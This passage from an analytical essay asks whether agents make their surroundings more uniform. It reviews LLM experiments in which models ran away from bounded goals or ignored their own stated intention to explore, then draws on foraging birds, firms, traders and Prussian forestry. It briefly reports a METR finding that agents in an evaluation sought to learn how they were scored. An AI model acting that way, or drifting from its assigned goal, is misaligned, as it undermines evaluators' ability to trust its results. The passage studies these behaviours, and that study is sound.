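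Pihlakas and colleagues' annotated logs include only runs with failures, so the numbering of the sheets gives a rough estimate of how many runs failed. If each sheet is one run, at least nine of the ten runs had some failure for GPT-4o mini with two variables, and at least six of ten did for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the balancing task without the hint. They add that a model usually doesn't recover after it starts to run away.

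### Maximizing or repeating

One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer is that a model falls back on maximizing without limit when it is uncertain. They call this the default assumption of reinforcement learning, which developers use in training language models.

Another possible explanation is that developers train models on rewards that add up. If 10 units of one thing score the same as 5 units each of two things, a model has no reason to learn balance. Adding the square roots of the amounts would reward balance, because 5 of each would score about 4.5 and 10 of one about 3.2. The researchers also suggest that a long, repetitive task may shift a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, somewhat as boredom or fatigue might in a person, though they advise caution about the comparison.

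The main rival explanation is that the model is repeating itself. A language model continues a text, and after forty steps much of that text is its own earlier answers. It may continue the pattern in those answers instead of following the instructions at the top. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers runaway text output, describes earlier work suggesting that generated text can fall into repetitive loops and that training contributes to this. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation, but does not settle why the runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives.

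Several of the published logs fit repetition better than maximizing. While GPT-4o mini was driving one variable to 11,000, it kept the second within about 10 units of its target in the steps shown. When the second variable fell 6 units short, the model consumed exactly 6 units to correct it and none of the first resource. An agent maximizing both variables would have raised both, and an agent maximizing only the first would have had no reason to correct the second.

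In the run that reached 232 above target, consumption later fell from 10 to 3, one unit at a time. A maximizer would not have cut back, and a competent regulator would have stopped at once. In a harvesting run, the same model kept taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation while the stock stayed full. But the researchers picked these few runs to illustrate failures, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

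The models didn't fail because they ran out of room for the history, since the failures began long before that point. They probably also understood the task, because they succeeded with one variable and, early on, with two. But every run kept the full history, so the experiment can't distinguish repetition from a drift towards maximizing. It also doesn't isolate the effect of having two goals, because adding a second variable changes the answer from one number to two. The prompts told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which might encourage maximizing, although the same words did little harm with only one variable.

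Pihlakas has proposed experiments that could distinguish between these explanations. One would show the model only the latest state, which is all it needs to choose correctly. If the runaway consumption stopped, repetition would be the likely cause. If the model still consumed more when the level was far above target, it could hardly be copying its earlier answers, since it would not see them. Other proposals are to repeat the instructions at intervals, or to insert a runaway episode into the history of a normal run and see whether the model continues it.

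Both models are far weaker than current ones, so we can't infer how often a current model would fail these tasks. The results do show that describing a bounded goal in a prompt, with rewards to match, is not always enough to make a model behave as if it had one.

### Models that intend to explore but choose the familiar

An experiment with newer models came closer to separating a model's goal from the influence of its history. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 choose a small number of experiments to run. The results came from seven existing datasets instead of a laboratory. In one dataset, a chemical reaction could use any of 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures. The model could try 50 of the 1,728 possible combinations,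 in ten rounds of five. The other datasets allowed between 30 and 100 experiments, and the researchers repeated each condition 15 times.

A model with so few tries has to divide them between variations on its best result so far and combinations for which it has little data. When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, they mentioned exploration in 92% of the passages. The researchers had another language model rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore, then compared the ratings with the experiments the models chose. They measured novelty by counting how many components differed from those of earlier experiments, so changing only the solvent counts as 1. They also measured how rare the choices were and how much they widened the range of options tried.

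After the researchers adjusted for exploration being easier in early rounds, the stated intention didn't correlate with novelty or rarity, and had only a weak positive correlation with new ground covered. The models stayed closer to their earlier experiments than every statistical method in the comparison except one, which changes only a single component of the best result so far. Models that reasoned first stayed even closer than those that didn't.

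Akke and colleagues argue that the models sincerely intended to explore but lacked the competence to do it. The choices alone could also suggest that the models preferred familiar results, like the agents that Berseth and colleagues trained to minimize surprise. But the models' choices matched their stated beliefs about which components were best fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, so they generally acted on what they wrote. Telling them explicitly to explore changed none of the measures of exploration. When the researchers gave them a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each option, all three correlations became positive.

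The researchers then removed the list of past experiments from the prompt but let the tool keep using the data. The models' choices followed their stated intentions more closely, and the models chose uncertain options about as often as a standard exploratory method does. A model with a settled preference for the familiar would presumably have kept choosing familiar options. Part of the change may be mechanical, since a model that can't see past results has to rely more on the tool. But that alone wouldn't obviously explain why its choices matched its stated intentions more closely, which the researchers take as a sign that the model's own behaviour had changed.

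This makes it more plausible that the history also caused the failures in *BioBlue*. However, the models choosing experiments overreacted to new results, while GPT-4o mini kept consuming as its rewards got worse. Staying close to the history also isn't always a mistake. Removing the history had no clear effect on the quality of the models' discoveries, perhaps because some of the datasets reward small changes to a good result.

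### Letting a model pay for calmer surroundings

Both studies test whether a model's behaviour fits its stated goal or intention, but neither lets the model make its environment less varied. In *BioBlue*, the fluctuations occur whatever the model does. In the other study, models choosing experiments could ignore most of the 1,728 combinations but couldn't remove any.

Agents with more freedom to act don't necessarily use it to simplify the world. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a bounded evaluation seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them. Like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips, they were trying to reduce their doubt by gathering information, which doesn't require a simpler world.

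Researchers could test for homogenization by slightly changing the one-variable task, which even the older models could manage. Suppose the level moves up or down by 20 at random after each choice, the model can correct it in either direction, and its loss is the squared distance from the target. The model can also accept a fixed loss at each step to halve the movements. By the earlier calculation for a regulator, halving them reduces the loss by up to 300 a step. A model told only to consume as much as possible should give up nothing to halve them.

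The researchers could then announce each movement in advance, so that the model could cancel it. A model that wanted calm only for the sake of control should then stop paying for calm. If it kept paying, it might value calm for its own sake, or it might just be repeating its earlier answers. The researchers would also have to hide those answers from the model to tell which.

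## Observations of animals, firms and states

Since 1980, biologists have been offering hungry animals a choice between steady and variable food supplies, similar to the choice proposed for language models. Firms and states are harder to experiment on, but historians and economists can observe how they reshape markets and landscapes. None of these agents has a written objective, so the interpretation of each case depends on how someone inferred the agent's goal.

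### Hungry animals and variable food

A small bird in winter has to store enough energy by dusk to survive a night without feeding. Biologists infer its goal from that need, assuming that natural selection favours the choices that make survival most likely. Under the resulting energy-budget rule, a bird that expects to store enough should prefer steady food, because a gamble could leave it short. If it expects to fall short, it should gamble, because it would starve on steady food. The agents needing 90 and 110 in the decision-theory table differ in the same way.

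Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam first tested the rule in 1980 on seven yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The birds preferred a constant number of seeds when they could expect to meet the day's needs, and a variable number with the same average when they could not. Five birds took part in the first condition and four in the second, including two that took part in both.

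In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) repeated the test with a related species. A 19-gram bird at 10°C ate about 765 millet seeds in a ten-hour day to keep its weight constant. It ate 163 of these in the first 90 minutes, so it needed another 602. Caraco then took the food away for some hours before supplying seeds at a fixed hourly rate. The last three columns of the table give numbers of experiments.

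| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour | Seeds expected (602 needed) | Preferred constant | No clear preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Each experiment offered a bird two dishes. For example, one might always hold four seeds while the other was equally likely to hold none or eight. The bird was made to visit the dishes 24 times to learn what they held, and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted the bird as preferring a dish if it chose that dish at least 18 times. The switch is striking, but the 84 experiments involved only four birds, and only two faced both positive and negative budgets.

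The design also had a flaw, as Kacelnik and Bateson point out in *Risky Theories* (1996). To keep each bird on its budget, the experimenters made it wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. The variable dish therefore came with variable delays, which animals almost always prefer to fixed ones. This can't explain the switch on its own, since the birds on positive budgets had variable delays too. The longer waits after large rewards also meant that a lucky bird could hardly increase its intake for the day. Even with equal waits, a bird on the negative budget would have made only about 68 choices between four seeds and a gamble on none or eight. Luck would typically have changed its total by about 33 seeds, but it was 332 short. If the birds were gambling to survive, they were probably following a habit that works better in the wild.

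Caraco and others later removed the flaw by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between four seeds and an equal chance of getting one or seven. They preferred the variable option at 1°C, when they needed more energy, and the constant option at 19°C.

### How the rule has fared

Later experiments have supported the rule much less consistently. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species. Among the experiments that varied both the amount of food and the animals' energy budgets, 14 found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch. They suspected that the real record was worse, because failures are harder to publish. By 2013, Kacelnik and El Mouden found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies, and the proportion of failures had risen over time. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston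 and Rosenström, 2023) repeats the count of 10 in 35.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, offer a partial defence. They point out that the rule gives the direction of the preference but not its strength. Suppose a bird's reserves at dusk follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and it needs R to survive. Then

chance of survival = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

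where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the bird needs 100 units and the variable food has a standard deviation of 33, its chances are as follows.

| Expected reserves | Survival with steady food | Survival with variable food |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 6.5% |
| 90 | 0% | 38% |
| 110 | 100% | 62% |
| 150 | 100% | 93.5% |
| 230 | 100% | Almost 100% |

Steady food makes a large difference to a bird that expects 110 units and almost none to one that expects 230. Natural selection would act only weakly against bad choices by the second bird, so a study of well-fed animals might find no preference even if the theory is right. This is a reasonable explanation of some failures, but it makes the theory harder to test. It also doesn't explain why Caraco's hungriest birds were so consistent when gambling could help them so little.

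Kacelnik and others prefer to explain these choices by how animals perceive amounts. According to Weber's law, an animal judges a difference relative to the amounts compared, so it can tell one seed from two more easily than seven from eight. On this account, an animal's attitude to variation is a side effect of perception and doesn't help it survive. Lim and colleagues object that this theory predicts only aversion to variable amounts, whereas some animals seek them. Houston and Rosenström list rats, pigeons, gorillas and several kinds of monkey that have sought variable amounts in simple tests with two equally likely amounts.

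The energy-budget rule also doesn't easily explain the order of an animal's choices. Under the rule, a bird that gambles because it is short of food should gamble again after losing, because it then needs food even more. Rats and monkeys often do the opposite, returning to the variable option after a win and leaving it after a loss. Animals' choices also depend on how experimenters present a gamble. Gorillas and orangutans showed no preference when a single cup might hold the food, but gambled when the food was under one of several cups, although the odds were the same.

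Recent results are still mixed. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, gave 46 lizards repeated choices between two mealworms and an even chance of none or four. On average, well-fed lizards chose the steady dish 9.9 times and the variable one 7.3 times, while lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the steady dish 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times. This is the predicted switch, though a mild one. The researchers didn't measure energy budgets, and the two groups' average changes in body mass were similar, so the starved lizards may not have faced the shortfall that the rule requires. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in variable patches when the journey between patches was short. When it was long, they treated both kinds alike rather than preferring the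 variable ones.

Some writers describe these animals as satisficers, because a bird with enough energy for the night gains nothing from more. Houston and Rosenström disagree, because a bird that has many nights to survive does better to begin each day with some energy in reserve. Extra energy is therefore still useful, though each further unit adds less. The same bird can have a threshold goal at dusk and something closer to a concave maximizing goal over the whole winter.

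An animal may also have two thresholds. In one of Houston and Rosenström's examples, surviving is worth 5 and surviving to breed is worth 7. If survival takes 80 units of food and breeding takes 120, a sure 100 is worth 5, an even chance of 80 or 120 is worth 6, and an even chance of 60 or 140 is worth 3.5, so the animal does best with moderate variation. Biologists have used such a model to explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred flowers with intermediate variation to both steadier and more variable ones.

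All these animals were choosing between food sources that someone else had set up, so the results are evidence about what steadiness is worth to an animal, and only indirectly about whether it would make its surroundings steadier. Many animals do alter their surroundings. In *Niche construction affects the variability and strength of natural selection*, Clark, Deffner and colleagues count nests, burrows and pupal cases among the ways organisms regulate the environment they experience. Caraco suggested that a bird in a poor environment might survive better by cutting its energy needs and continuing to avoid risk, which in Ashby's terms is lowering the standard.

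### Firms that want security

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March inferred firms' goals by observing how managers made decisions. They concluded that firms satisfice, meaning that managers have targets for things like sales, inventory and profit, and look for a new course of action mainly when they miss a target.

Cyert and March also argued that firms avoid uncertainty in two ways. Firms react to problems as they come up, so they don't have to forecast. They also arrange a "negotiated environment", using contracts, industry customs and standard procedures to make other people's behaviour predictable. The second way is a kind of homogenization, since it reduces the number of things suppliers and rivals might do.

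Their best-known evidence is about pricing. A department-store buyer would divide an item's cost by 0.6 and round to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $3 sold for $4.95. A computer model built on such rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the penny. If competing stores follow the same custom, they don't have to guess each other's prices. The result is good evidence that the buyers used simple rules, but data from one department of one store can't show how often firms try to make their markets more predictable, or whether they adopt common rules for that purpose.

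In *The New Industrial State* (1967), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the managers of very large companies want a secure minimum of profit first and growth after that, which combines a threshold goal with an open-ended one. He inferred these goals from the managers' position, since they usually own little of the business and lose their independence if it makes a loss. They also have a lot to lose from surprises. Ford, for example, spent three and a half years and about $59 million preparing the Mustang before it sold any. In Galbraith's account, managers therefore buy up their suppliers, sign long contracts, use their company's size to hold prices steady and advertise to manage what customers want.

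Critics questioned how much of this large companies achieve. Harold Demsetz tested several of Galbraith's claims on American data in *Where Is the New Industrial State?* (1974) and found little support for them. American car makers, which were among Galbraith's main examples, later lost much of their home market to Japanese rivals. That weakens Galbraith's claim about how much power large companies have more than his claim about what their managers want, since managers may want a quiet market without being able to get one.

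Mergers provide a more direct test of whether firms try to bring uncertain partners under control. Jeffrey Pfeffer found in 1972 that American firms tended to buy companies in industries with which they already traded heavily. Sydney Finkelstein repeated the analysis in 1997 and found a weaker relationship. Even a strong relationship would not show that firms were trying to reduce uncertainty, because a firm might buy a supplier to save money.

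The clearest evidence about goals comes from gold mining, because managers' contracts set out how they gain from a mine's success. Peter Tufano's *Who Manages Risk?* (1996) compared North American mining companies that could sell their gold in advance at a fixed price. Companies whose managers held more shares protected themselves more against changes in the gold price, while those whose managers held more share options protected themselves less. An option pays more the further the share price rises but can't be worth less than nothing however far it falls, so its holder has a convex payoff and some reason to welcome variation. The managers worked in the same industry and faced the same gold price, so differences in pay are a plausible cause, although cautious managers may also have chosen different contracts. Companies that sold gold in advance passed the risk of price changes to someone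 else, and the gold price continued to vary.

Firms may gamble when they are doing badly, as hungry birds are thought to. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas reported in 1988 that among firms with below-average returns, the worst performers had the most variable profits. Joachim Henkel (2009) showed that much of this pattern could be a statistical illusion. If a firm's occasional large losses are bigger than its windfalls, those losses both lower its average profit and make its profits more variable, even if the firm never chose to gamble.

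### Traders who live off variation

Oi's flexible firm earns more when prices vary, while traders would have no business without differences in price. Their goal is easier to infer than a manager's, since many trade mainly for profit and earn a share of it. Vitol and Trafigura, two of the largest commodity traders, reported record profits for 2022, when energy prices swung widely. Average prices were also unusually high that year, so the variation may not fully explain the profits.

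Yet trading tends to reduce the variation it depends on. Suppose a good sells for 80 in summer and 120 in winter, storage is free, and each unit stored from summer to winter narrows the gap by 1. A trader with no competitors who stores *q* units earns *q* × (40 − *q*). To maximize profit, that trader stores 20 units, which earns 400 and preserves half of the gap. If many profit-maximizing traders compete, each has a reason to store more as long as any gap remains, so together they close it and earn nothing, even though none of them wants to close it.

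### The forest as a source of timber

States have sometimes had far more power over their surroundings than any firm has over its market. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how officials in Prussia and Saxony began remaking their forests in the late eighteenth century. He infers the officials' goal from what they counted, mainly the timber and firewood a forest could yield each year. They left out most of what villagers took from the forest, such as fodder, medicinal plants and food.

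At first the foresters measured the forest as it was. In one method, assistants walked through it with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the right colour into every trunk. The number of nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Later foresters made the trees easier to count. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of the same age and a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows.

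The officials might have wanted stability, the highest yield or easy measurement, and each would have affected the forest differently. A steady supply does not require a uniform forest. If trees take 80 years to grow, planting them all at once would produce a single harvest every 80 years. The simplest way to get the same amount of wood every year is to divide the forest into 80 plots and cut one a year. Each plot is uniform, but the forest as a whole contains trees of every age.

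The goal of maximum yield better explains the loss of species. Spruce grew fast and sold well, so an official who could effortlessly keep track of every tree would still have replaced the slower-growing ones. By the test used earlier for the airline and the paperclip maximizer, this uniformity was a by-product of the goal, not a means of control.

Foresters planted trees of the same age in rows because this made the forest easier to measure. If the volumes of individual trees have a standard deviation of 50% of the average, a forester has to measure about 100 trees to estimate the average with a standard error of 5%. If the standard deviation is 10%, four trees are enough. A uniform plantation also takes less skill to manage, because one set of instructions works everywhere. An official with perfect knowledge of the forest would have had no use for either advantage, so this part of the change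 was homogenization for the sake of control.

Scott treats revenue and measurement as closely connected, because the state measured what it could sell and then grew what it could measure. That seems right, but it makes the separate causes hard to weigh. The results do suggest that the method failed to produce stability. The first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Many stands grew much worse in the second generation, and forests of one species and one age were more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what they had removed. Because the trees took most of a century to grow, officials could retire long before their mistake became visible.

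### Rooms that suit robots

People already simplify surroundings for machines, which rarely do it themselves. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), calls this "enveloping". A dishwasher, for example, is a closed box in which a simple machine can wash plates, so engineers don't have to build a robot that washes them at a sink as a person would. Floridi sees the same pattern in factories and warehouses laid out around what their robots can do. He warns that people may end up adapting their own lives to such machines without really deciding to.

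The dishwasher has no preference about its surroundings. Its designers wanted clean plates at a reasonable price, and a box was cheaper than a more capable robot. The case therefore supports Ashby's point that a controller with few responses needs fewer disturbances, but it is not evidence that machines seek simplicity. In the household habits that Hammond, Converse and Grass described, by contrast, the agent that benefits does the arranging. The need for an envelope can also shrink as machines improve. Waymo's driverless taxis use sensors and detailed maps to drive on ordinary city streets, whereas an earlier generation of vehicles needed rails.

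### Comparing these cases with artificial agents

If an observer infers from a company's long contracts that it wants security, that wish can't then be used to explain the contracts. The studies of juncos and mining companies avoid this circular reasoning because researchers measured the birds' needs and the managers' pay separately from their choices. Similarly, AI developers who write down a reward before training starts have a record of it that doesn't depend on the system's behavior. But a system's effective goal may differ from the one its developers intended, as seems to have happened when GPT-4o mini kept consuming far beyond its target.

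Another problem is that Scott was looking for large schemes that failed, so his book can show that a narrow goal sometimes produces a uniform forest, but not how often. Estimating that would require a list of states that wanted timber just as much, including those that left their forests mixed.

An agent's power also affects whether it makes the world less varied. A junco can't make the winter milder and a mining company can't fix the price of gold, so their restraint is poor evidence about an agent that could. The Prussian state could replant a whole forest, and did, but it had a limited number of foresters to count the trees, so uniformity saved it labor. A very capable AI might not need that saving. It might leave alone variety that only made counting harder, but still clear whatever reduced the yield.

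A better comparison would hold power fixed and change only the goal. A government could lease similar tracts of mixed woodland to companies under three different contracts. One would pay by the tonne, another would pay a fixed sum for reaching a minimum harvest, and the third would penalize any change in the annual harvest. Researchers could count the species on each tract after thirty years. The companies would have to be free to replant as they liked, and few governments would agree to that. Developers could run the same comparison within days, using AI agents in a simulated forest.
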